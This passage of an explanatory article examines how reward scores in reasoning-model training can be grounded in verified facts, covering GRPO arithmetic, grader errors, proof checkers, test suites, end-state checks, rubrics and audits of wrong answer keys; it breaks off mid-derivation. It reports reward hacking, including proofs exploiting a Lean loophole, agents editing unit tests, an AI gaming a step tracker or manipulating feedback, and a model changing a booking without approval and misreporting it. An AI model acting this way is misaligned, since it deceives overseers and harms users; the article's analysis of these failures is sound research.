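# Grounded reward signals: checking that scores in reasoning-model training follow verified facts

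## How reasoning models are trained on scores

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work, sometimes thousands of words, before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) made this type of model well known. Much of what sets these models apart from earlier chatbots comes from reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. In this stage, the model produces answers, a procedure scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. Because these scores guide the training, it matters a great deal whether they are grounded, meaning that they are based on a verified answer, an executed test or a reliable source.

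### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the later stages of language-model training, reduces the training loop to three steps. First, the model generates several answers to each of many questions. Next, training takes gradient steps (small adjustments to the model's internal weights) towards the correct answers. The process then repeats with the same questions.

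DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes training R1-Zero, a version of its model, by reinforcement learning alone. Each step sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions and scored all 512. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The scores came from programs that checked the final answer and the layout of the response, but not whether the reasoning leading to the answer made sense.

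R1-Zero went through its question set only about 1.6 times. According to Lambert, other runs can return to the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times. A scoring mistake on one of those questions then repeats on every pass.

### Graders, and the two ways they go wrong

A grader, which many papers call a "verifier", is anything that turns an answer into a score. The simplest kind is a rule-based checker, which is an ordinary program. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20. It writes its working and puts the final answer in a box. The program extracts the boxed answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's function on test inputs and checks the results. For example, a Fibonacci function must return 55 for input 10.

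The 77 is the reference answer, which the dataset records as correct. A dataset's reference answers together make up its answer key. Ground truth, by contrast, is whether an answer is actually right. Research papers often use "ground truth" for the reference answer, which is harmless unless the key contains a mistake.

A model grader is a language model that judges an answer, with or without seeing the reference answer. DeepSeek-AI used its general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 as a model grader to select some of the examples for a later training stage. It gave DeepSeek-V3 the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and instructed it to write an analysis followed by "correct" or "incorrect".

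A reward model is a model trained to score answers, usually using judgements that people or other models made about earlier answers. DeepSeek-AI trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. It predicts which answers would be preferred, and has no reference answer to compare them with.

Any of these graders can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found maths problems with several valid answers of which the key recorded only one. A checker that relies on such a key rejects every other valid answer, which produces false negatives.

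### One group worked by hand

The algorithm behind R1 is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO (proximal policy optimization), measures each answer against the prediction of a second model, usually about as large as the one in training. GRPO does without the second model and compares each answer with the others in its group. If the $G$ answers to one question receive scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

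$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change, within limits that keep any single update small. In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, so if faulty working happens to lead to a correct final answer, training makes the faulty working more likely too.

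If 2 of 8 answers are right and the grader makes no mistakes, the scores are two 1s and six 0s. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

If the grader accepts one of the wrong answers, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to about 0.484. The three accepted answers each get +1.29, and the five rejected ones each get −0.77. Training then reinforces the accepted wrong answer as strongly as the right ones, which get about a quarter less reinforcement than before.

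| The group of 8 | Answers accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, no grading error | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 right, grader also accepts a wrong one | 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 2 right, grader rejects one of them | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| None right, grader accepts a wrong one | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

The last row is the worst case. When a question is too hard for the model, a faultless grader gives all eight answers a zero, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. If the grader wrongly marks one answer correct, that answer gets the largest advantage possible in a group of eight.

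In general, if the grader accepts a share $p$ of the group, accepted answers get an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and rejected ones get $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. These values depend only on the grader's decisions, whether or not those decisions are correct. The formulas also show that, as Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

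The figures above use a standard deviation that divides by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Software that divides by one less than the group size gives +1.62 and −0.54 for the first row. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice of divisor among the things that affect the estimate, and includes a small constant in the formula to prevent division by zero when all the scores are equal.

### Why checkers displaced reward models in mathematics and code

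Reward models came first and are the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which suits qualities like clarity or helpfulness that can't be checked against a known answer. Reward models imitate people's preferences, and their weakness is that a model in training can learn to score highly without producing answers those people prefer.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of optimising a language model against a proxy reward model. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human and treated its scores as the "gold" standard. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold score first rose and later fell.

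The simplest kind of optimisation is to draw many answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. With this method, the gold score followed the curve $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and, by the formula, the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a similar rise and fall, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$ in the formula.

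More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows. Doubling the useful $K$ therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. Both experiments use one model as the truth for another, so they provide little evidence about human preferences themselves, but they do isolate the effect of training on an imperfect copy of a standard.

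Shao and colleagues first ran GRPO on school and competition mathematics with a reward model they had trained on rule-based judgements of correctness. For R1's reasoning tasks, DeepSeek-AI removed the learned model and used the rules directly. It said that neural reward models "are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", meaning that the model in training finds ways to raise its score without giving better answers. Retraining the reward model would also have required more computing power and complicated the pipeline. The company kept reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use could lead to hacking.

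Slightly before R1, Lambert and colleagues named the checker-based method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tulu 3* (2024). They kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The training set had about 30,000 prompts, half from two maths datasets and half instructions with constraints that a program can check. When the team added reward-model scores to the verifiable ones, results on their maths test got worse and the averages across tests got noisier. Lambert points to STaR and TRICE, projects from 2022 and 2023 that had already trained models on whether the final answer was correct.

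The method was nearly called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". Lambert explains that this would have been slightly inaccurate because, while a maths problem may have one recorded answer to compare with, any number of different programs can pass the same unit tests, and a checking function can handle them all. The chosen name has another advantage, perhaps an accidental one, in that "verifiable" means a program can run a check, without implying that the check agrees with the facts.

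Checkers did not eliminate over-optimisation either. When Lambert and colleagues loosened the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, its average score across all their tests usually fell. Lambert writes in his textbook that models are robust to over-optimisation in maths and code. That is slightly at odds with this result, although many of the tests in the average measured skills that the checkers did not cover.

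### Tasks without an automatic check

Most work that people want from a model is harder to check than an answer in a maths contest. DeepSeek-AI left even mathematical proofs out of R1's training questions because their correctness was hard to determine, and said that reliable reward models are hard to build for tasks such as writing. Developers have since extended the training loop in two main ways.

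One approach is to build checks where none existed. *UI-Mate* (2026), a project on models that operate graphical software, generates each task with a small program that inspects the computer's state after an attempt. The program must return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference state where the task is complete. A program can meet this requirement and still fail to match the task's instruction, so a second stage tests and repairs it.

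The other is the rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, presents them as a complement to verifiable rewards and as a substitute where no program can check the response. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric for medical questions. There, a model grader decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive points.

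Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for sending the patient to hospital and 3 for naming the likely cause, and takes off 4 for recommending a dangerous drug. A response that sends the patient to hospital but also recommends the drug scores (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125. If the grader overlooks the drug, the same response scores 5/8 = 0.625.

The usefulness of the reward also depends on the question. *QUBRIC* (2026) attributes uninformative rewards to loosely structured questions, which lead to vague criteria. Its method rewrites the questions before writing the rubrics.

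Rubric-based rewards again depend on a language model's judgement. Plesner and colleagues describe a hierarchy with an oracle at the top that always returns the truth but that nobody can build. Strong models come next and approximate the oracle, followed by cheaper models that supply the actual training scores. They note that agreement between the cheaper and stronger models does not establish that either is correct.

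### From fact to score

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* gives the "absence of reward model error" as the key advantage of RLVR and names one remaining failure, in which an incorrect solution passes the check. RLVR does avoid reward model error, but the guide's list of checkable domains includes factual questions that a program checks against a database, and errors in the database can make those scores wrong. Zhu and Kang distinguish two sources of error. The recorded answer can be wrong, or the function that compares answers with it can be faulty. For questions based on documents, it helps to trace the score back through a chain of five links: fact, source document, reference answer, grader, and score.

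Suppose a question is about the year a bridge opened, which was 1932. The source document, a local history, may give 1931, the year the builders finished. Whoever writes the reference answer may miscopy 1932 as 1923. The grader may take the last number in the response as the answer, when that number is the bridge's length in metres. Programming tasks have the same chain, with the specification as the source and the test suite as the reference answer.

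An error at any of these links reaches the training algorithm as a 0 or 1 that looks like any other. Shao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the methods they had reviewed "fully TRUST" the reward signal, and they doubted that it could always be reliable. They cited PRM800K, a dataset of human judgements on steps in mathematical solutions, in which about 20% of the annotations were wrong despite careful work by trained annotators.

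A group of eight answers to the bridge question might include two that give the correct year, 1932, three that give 1931, which matches the incorrect answer key, and three that give other years. The three answers that match the key get +1.29, while the two correct answers get −0.77, the same as the three that give other years. The program compared the numbers correctly all eight times, but by the definitions above, the results include three false positives and two false negatives.

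## What makes a reward grounded

Some researchers call a reward grounded when it measures what an action did in the world, and others when it depends on an answer that somebody has verified. A reward can meet either standard without meeting the other.

### Consequences and verified answers

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that rewards should be based on the consequences of a model's actions. They object to what they call human prejudgement, where an expert rates a cake recipe or a treatment plan before anyone has tried it. A model trained on such ratings gets no credit for a strategy that the expert underestimates, so they expect the expert's judgement to limit its performance. They would instead reward a health assistant for changes in the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor for exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards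 by reporting consequences, such as whether a cake they ate was tasty.

One of their examples is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs.

In RLVR, the reward usually depends on a verified answer, like the 77 in the prime-number example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People or models wrote that answer in advance, which makes it look rather like prejudgement. Silver and Sutton warn that a model trained to match expert answers may inherit the experts' mistakes. They write that a model trained this way 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newtonian terms. An answer key from that period would mark a correct relativistic answer wrong. Yet they also cite DeepSeek's work, which relied on recorded answers, as a success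 for learning from self-generated data, so the line between the two meanings isn't sharp.

A step counter has the opposite problem. Its readings come from the environment, but they make a poor reward for fitness if nobody has checked that a higher count means a fitter user. A reward is fully grounded only if someone has checked its link to the facts at every stage from the source to the grader, which is more than either meaning requires. Measurements and answer keys can both meet this standard, but they don't meet it automatically.

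### A faithful measurement of the wrong thing

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) responds to Silver and Sutton's example of a user who asks an AI to improve their fitness, with the reward based on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The AI could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. If the goal is to learn Spanish and the reward is an exam result, it could bribe the examiner. In both cases the signal comes from the environment and the instrument works as designed, but the AI is rewarded for the wrong behaviour. Van Roy (2025) makes the same point in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* with King Midas, whose wish came true exactly as he had worded it.

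Silver and Sutton had already suggested a partial answer, in which a neural network could combine the environmental signals into a reward and the user's feedback could keep adjusting the combination. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver applies this to the thought experiment of an AI that covers the world in paperclips. He argues that once the paperclips began to cause distress, the system would detect the distress signals and start to optimise for something else.

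Byrnes replies that feedback is one more measurement, which a capable AI could raise by coercing or manipulating the person who gives it. Byrnes also argues that adjusting the combination doesn't help if every available combination rewards something dangerous.

Byrnes is writing about future agents that learn almost everything from reinforcement and make long-term plans in the real world. By contrast, a model that answers a maths question during training normally has no access to the answer key, so it can't tamper with it. Developers can also watch what a model does, change the reward and train again. Byrnes agrees that this works today, and expects it to fail only when an AI can anticipate the correction and plan around it. Rewarding progress over the next hour instead of the next five years would remove some of the incentive to seize control, but Byrnes points out that it would also give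 up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

These replies limit the objection to fewer systems, but I don't think they answer its central point. A signal can come directly from the world and still not measure what anyone wanted. Coding agents already have some of the access that Byrnes worries about, since an agent that can edit its unit tests can make them all return "true". It therefore makes sense to ask what a high score establishes and how far that is from what the developer cares about.

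### Six kinds of check

The table ranks the main options roughly by strength, measured by how little a person still has to take on trust after a pass. The order can change in particular cases. For example, a carefully audited answer key is better than a careless test suite.

| Basis of the score | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from the accepted axioms | Whether the statement means what the question meant | Writing a faithful formal statement |
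| Executed tests | The program behaves correctly on the inputs tried | All other inputs | Writing good tests and running code safely |
| End state of an environment | The records are as the task required | Anything outside the records | Building the environment and specifying the right outcome |
| Reference answer | The final answer matches the recorded one | Whether the record is right | Establishing each answer |
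| Source passage | The answer agrees with the document | Whether the document is right | Finding the passage and judging whether it supports the answer |
| Rubric | A grader judged that the response met the criteria | Whether the grader was right, and whatever the criteria omit | Writing criteria and judging every response |

### Machine-checked proof

In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a theorem and its proof are both code. A small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the theorem. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well, because the checker will reject any nonsense they produce and they will have to try again. Kleppmann thinks it "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past" such a checker, because it is small and itself verified.

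The weak point is the statement, because somebody has to translate the question into Lean and the kernel cannot compare the translation with the original. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems in 13 versions, about 10,000 problems in all. Its programs looked for risky expressions, tried to prove that the risk could not arise, and reported the cases where that failed. For example, Lean defines 2/0 as 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula that is correct on paper can mean something else in Lean.

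The audit produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings that may be harmless. A language model reviewed the warnings for the ProverBench collection and dismissed about a third. But 398 findings had machine-checkable evidence of a defect, such as a counterexample to the statement. Half of these were axioms in ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a solver can simply cite it. The audit counted copies of the same problem separately, so neither total is an error rate.

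Some of the defects make a problem too easy. In one collection, the assumptions of a theorem contradicted each other, so any conclusion could be proved from them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe how Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, resolved problem 124 in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean version was weaker than the problem Erdős intended, and people noticed the mistake only when the system found a trivial proof.

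Other defects make a problem impossible. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two theorem-proving models on 20 statements with such defects. Neither model solved any. After the team corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two.

In GRPO, an impossible statement only wastes computing time, while one that is too weak lets trivial proofs earn a reward. The worst combination is an impossible statement and a loophole in the checking software, because if only one attempt exploits the loophole, training strongly reinforces that attempt. At least three proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on such a loophole, a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command report success for a theorem the kernel had not checked in the ordinary way. The bug has since been fixed. Kleppmann's confidence seems justified for the kernel, but less so for the software around it.

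Experts also get statements wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 papers, and reviewed them all by hand. An audit by AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50, which the team fixed before release.

Proofs have meanwhile become much easier to produce. Less than seven weeks after the 50 statements went onto a public leaderboard, entrants had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. For a developer who wants to train on proofs, most of the work is increasingly in writing the formal statements. In some fields this is still impractical. Browning and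 colleagues judged that 30 of the 207 papers they considered relied on definitions that would take a major research project to formalise.

Machine-checked proof has also spread to ordinary software, where it used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project began with fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof can cover every input up to some limit, including those a fuzz test never tries.

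According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that the compiled programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The guarantee applies to 239 specified entry points and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. An image library could satisfy a property like this while decoding every picture wrongly. I suspect the project could cover so many libraries partly because "does not crash" is far easier to state formally than "decodes the picture correctly".

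### Executed tests

Tests need no formal statement, only examples of correct behaviour and a safe place to run the code, but they establish much less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a Fibonacci function that must return 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that returns any input below 2 unchanged, and 55 for every other input, passes all three tests and gets the same reward as a correct one.

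Some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed. Under that rule, a Fibonacci function that just returns its input gets two thirds of the reward, because the first two Fibonacci numbers happen to equal their positions. Developers therefore need to test the test suite itself before training a model on it.

### The end state of an environment

A changed hotel booking involves no theorem and no program to test, but it does leave records. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built ThinkingBox, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and uses software tools to change a database. Every attempt at a task starts from the same data. When the attempt ends, a program compares the database with the state the task should have produced, and looks for wrong values, missing changes and unwanted extras such as a duplicate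 ticket. Each of the $m$ checks returns 0 or 1, and the reward is their product:

$$V = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i, \qquad c_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

A single failed check reduces the reward to zero. The agent can otherwise take any route that leads to the right state.

*ThinkingBox*, by Kundu and Milletari of Microsoft (2026), gives an example in which a traveller asks to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room. The company's rules require a manager to approve such a change beforehand. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weights model, made the change without approval, refunded money and told the traveller that everything was done. A grader given only the conversation might well have accepted those attempts.

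The team then trained the model with GRPO, using $V$ as the reward, on 187 tasks outside their 507-task benchmark. They ran the untrained model on each candidate task and kept those with an estimated success rate between 8% and 90%. Even at a success rate of 8%, about half of all groups of eight attempts contain no success and so have no effect on training. After 50 training steps, the model left the traveller's booking and payments alone in all 20 attempts. The number of benchmark tasks it completed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, and its average success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%.

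This is good evidence that end-state rewards can train an agent to handle records more reliably, but not that the agent describes its work honestly. On 477 of the 507 tasks, nothing checks the final message, so an agent can make the right changes, misreport them, and still pass, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The training reward and the benchmark result came from the same kind of check, so they share the same gaps.

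The correct end state is also a kind of reference answer, because people specified it. Li and colleagues inspected every task by hand and excluded those with several defensible outcomes. They also had to build five fictional companies, with 3 to 18 backend systems each and policies of up to 3,684 words. This work makes the reward more trustworthy, but it is also why there are only hundreds of tasks.

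### Reference answers and source passages

Comparing a response with a recorded answer costs almost nothing, so the expense lies in making sure that the record is right. One ProverBench problem concerns the integer solutions of $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4xy$. With $u = y - 2x$, it gives the general solution as

$$x + u\sqrt{3} = (2 + \sqrt{3})^n$$

Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the left-hand side has its variables swapped and should be $u + x\sqrt{3}$. For $n = 1$, the printed formula gives $x = 2$ and $y = 5$, which make the two sides of the original equation 28 and 40. The corrected formula gives $x = 1$ and $y = 4$, which make both sides 16. If a training set used the printed formula as its reference answer, even a flawless comparison program would reject every correct solution and reward the mistake.

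When a grader checks a response against a passage in a document, a pass shows only that the two agree. Li and colleagues used "grounded" in a third and much weaker sense when they audited 19,390 messages from their simulated users. They labelled a message "grounded" if it was consistent with the task's facts and the earlier conversation, and said explicitly that this did not make it true. If a simulated user invented a detail and later repeated it, the repetition could count as grounded because the detail was now part of the conversation.

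Judging consistency is also difficult. Two language models did the labelling and debated the cases they disagreed on. Human reviewers confirmed all 60 of the "grounded" labels they sampled, but only about half of the 60 "ungrounded" ones.

Even excellent sources contain errors. In 7 of the 50 papers that Browning and colleagues formalised, the theorem was false as printed because the text left out an assumption. One theorem, for example, sets an upper limit proportional to a logarithm, but in the simplest case the logarithm is zero and the limited quantity is positive. Nearly all the omissions are trivial, and a specialist would supply the missing assumption automatically, but a grader that relied on the printed text would accept the false version. Agreement with a document is even weaker evidence when another document contradicts it.

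### Rubrics

Li and colleagues used rubrics for only 30 of their 507 tasks, where success depended on something the database could not record. In some of these, the agent must not reveal a hotel's confidential classification. A language model judges whether the final message meets the requirement, and the agent gets the reward only if the database is also correct, which makes the test stronger than either check alone.

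They decided against rubrics for the other 477 tasks because they wanted the main measure to be deterministic, and a model's judgements vary. As a result, misreporting could go undetected. That seems reasonable for a benchmark but more doubtful for training, because giving a model full reward for a false account of its work does nothing to discourage false accounts.

A rubric is also limited to what its author thought of. A message that keeps the hotel's classification secret but states the wrong refund can still satisfy a criterion that covers only the classification.

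### A question to ask of any score

The same test applies to all six kinds of check: could a false answer have scored high, and who would notice?

For the faulty Fibonacci function, the answer is yes, and anyone who read the code or tried the number 7 would notice. If an answer key gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge, only someone who checked another source would notice. A booking agent that misreports its work might fool everyone during training, and the first person to notice could be a real customer. People noticed the Erdős problem because the proof was suspiciously easy for a supposedly hard result, but in a training run that produces thousands of proofs a day, there may be nobody reading them. If nobody would notice, the developer needs another check, or a person who reads a sample of the high-scoring answers.

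It also helps to check whether a right answer could have scored low. The impossible Lean statements are hard to spot because a model that fails to prove a false theorem looks just like a model that isn't good enough to prove a true one.

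## Finding wrong answers in the answer key

Wrong answers in the key can be as hard to spot as impossible Lean statements, and they are common. Researchers who rechecked published datasets between 2024 and 2026 found faults in a few per cent to more than half of the items.

### How reference answers come to be wrong

Some errors are clerical. Many datasets begin as printed exams, which software has to split into questions, options and answers. In early versions of *JFinBench* (2026), a set of Japanese financial exam questions, human reviewers found that the software had mistaken numbered statements inside a question for the answer options and had left "continued on the next page" in the text. One accountancy question gives four statements and asks which two are true. The answer is option 4, meaning the second and third statements. If the software mistook the statements for the options, "4"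 would mean the fourth statement instead.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found similar errors in MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Most of the unclear answer options came from faulty parsing, and some questions made no sense alone because they referred to a previous question.

Expert authors make mistakes too. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, corrected a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes each token and a target model accepts it with probability

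$$r = \min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right)$$

The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model is used in both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The recorded answer was "less than 1", with an explanation about small numerical differences between GPU routines.

Other questions, even clear ones, have several right answers, of which the answer key may list only one. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined VQA v2, a dataset in which ten people answered each question about a photo. For one question, the official answer is "london traveler", which three of the ten people gave, while the models answered "tourist". Four or fewer people gave the official answer for 0.2% of yes/no questions, 20% of questions about numbers and 34% of the rest.

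Answers also go out of date, particularly in medicine, where treatment guidelines change. *From Small to Large* (2026) audited 612 medical answers and gave outdated ones their own category.

An answer key written by a model depends partly on which model wrote it. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested whether models could produce a word from its definition, using lists of acceptable answers. Llama-3.1-70B, a model from a different family, then rebuilt the lists for 299 English items. The new list was identical to the original for 61% of the items, and for another 28% it added answers without removing any. Scoring with the new lists changed 5% to 7% of the failure verdicts. For 300 Chinese items, only 29% of the lists were identical, and 17% to 26% of the failure verdicts changed. Llama models gained the most from the Llama-written lists.

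### Checking the key against several models

The usual way to find errors in an answer key is to have several unrelated models answer every question, then look for questions where they agree with each other but not with the key. Unrelated models can get a question wrong in many different ways, so their agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. Experts then check these questions and a random sample of the others.

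*MMGist* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, used a fuller version of this procedure. A program flagged questions that all 12 models failed and questions where the majority answer differed from the key. It also flagged questions with near-ties between answers, which suggest ambiguity, and questions where it could extract an answer from fewer than half of the responses, which suggest a scoring fault. Five models from different companies then judged each flagged question twice, the second time after seeing all five first judgements. Human experts reviewed the questions the models still considered faulty. The second round lets a model correct an oversight but makes the five judgements less independent.

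The best evidence on how well agreement between models identifies wrong answer keys comes from a preprint of 1 December 2026 by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. In 69 cases, all twelve models gave the same answer and the key had a different one. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong in all 63, while the models were right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts answered the second with an option that neither the models nor the key had given. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already found 34 of the errors, so 29 were new.

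One of the questions is what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The answer in the key is that both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. They are right, because a $1,000 import adds $1,000 to consumer spending and subtracts $1,000 from net exports, and GDP includes both.

The check can take very little work on a small dataset. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) took 73 multiple-choice statistics questions, picked out those that at most one model had answered correctly, and compared them with the original exams. Two had wrong answers in the key, both among the 25 multiple-choice questions from one high-school exam. The others were hard, needed an image, or depended on another question.

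### Errors that agreement misses

MMLU-Redux had already corrected the answer keys for 85 of Yue and Vance's questions. All twelve models disagreed with the original key on only 34 of these, so a search for unanimous disagreement would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

This search misses an error if even one model gives the recorded answer. That model may have learned the same misconception as the key's author or been trained on the published key. If all twelve models share the misconception, the item looks like an easy question, and lowering the threshold for agreement won't reveal the error.

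Shared misconceptions need not explain all 51 misses, though. If each model answers 93% of such questions correctly and their errors are independent, all twelve will be right on only $0.93^{12}$, or about 42%, of the questions. Independent errors alone could therefore produce a miss rate close to the one Yue and Vance observed.

A lower threshold catches more of these errors but also raises more false alarms. *From Small to Large* includes 94 medical questions on which none of its twelve models matched the answer key and at least eight agreed on a different answer. Its audit found problems with 59 of them (63%), compared with at least 91% of Yue and Vance's 69. The comparison is rough because the datasets and review methods differ.

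The design of that audit is worth copying. It mixed questions that all twelve models had missed, questions on which the leading models disagreed, and 60 random questions that all twelve had solved. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't know which group a question came from and chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then re-examined all 136 objections, and 125 stood. Including solved questions makes it possible to find a wrong key that every model had matched. But the auditor was also a language model and could have the same misconception, so people need to check the solved questions.

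Yue and Vance's results also allow a rough estimate of how many wrong keys remain. If unanimous disagreement finds 40% of all wrong keys, as it did of the 85 known ones, then the 63 it found imply a total of about 158. About 95 of those would be among the 5,337 questions it didn't flag, a rate of 1.8%. Experts who checked a random 300 of those questions should expect to find about five wrong keys. The real total may well be higher, since the wrong keys that experts have already noticed are probably easier to find than the rest.

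Other automatic signals have not removed the need for that random sample. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) looked for flawed questions using the probabilities that models assign to the answer options. In 373 MMLU questions, its signals found two to four of the nine flaws that experts had confirmed. This was better than picking questions at random, but the paper recommends the signals only for deciding which questions people should check first.

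### Relabelling data that was supposed to be wrong

Zhu and Kang had the opposite problem, because they wanted a dataset in which every recorded answer was wrong, to measure the effect on training. Earlier researchers had built a supposedly "100% incorrect" dataset from answers that a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gave to problems in the mathematics training set DeepScaleR. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers and found that 8 were correct. In some cases the original key listed only one of several valid answers, and in others the checking program failed to recognise the right answer in a different form.

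They cleaned the data in four steps:

1. GPT-5 Pro received each problem with its original reference answer and listed every valid answer.
2. A program called math-verify compared the supposedly wrong answer with that list.
3. If the program found no match, GPT-5 judged whether the answer was nevertheless equivalent to one on the list.
4. Zhu and Kang inspected 100 random items by hand. When they found mistakes by GPT-5, they added the pattern to its instructions, ran the judging again and drew a new sample.

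After two rounds of the last step, the final 100 items contained no errors. The process removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. The answer key had omitted valid answers for 9.0% of the original set.

The 16.4% is low compared with the first sample. If 16.4% were the true share of correct answers, a random sample of 20 items would include 8 or more correct answers only about once in a hundred draws. Zhu and Kang present their figure as a minimum, but the clean final sample makes it unlikely that many correct answers remained, so the first 20 items were probably an unusual draw.

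This procedure suits its purpose better than it would suit repairing an ordinary answer key. If GPT-5 Pro wrongly lists an answer as valid, Zhu and Kang lose one item from a large dataset. But if a developer added that answer to a key used for training, the grader would produce a false positive every time a model gave it. Anyone repairing a key therefore has to verify each added answer.

### How much a clean sample proves

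Zhu and Kang conclude from their 100 clean items that GPT-5's true error rate as a judge is at most 3%, with 95% confidence. The derivation is short. If a share $p$ of the items is wrong, a random item is right with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent items are all right with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

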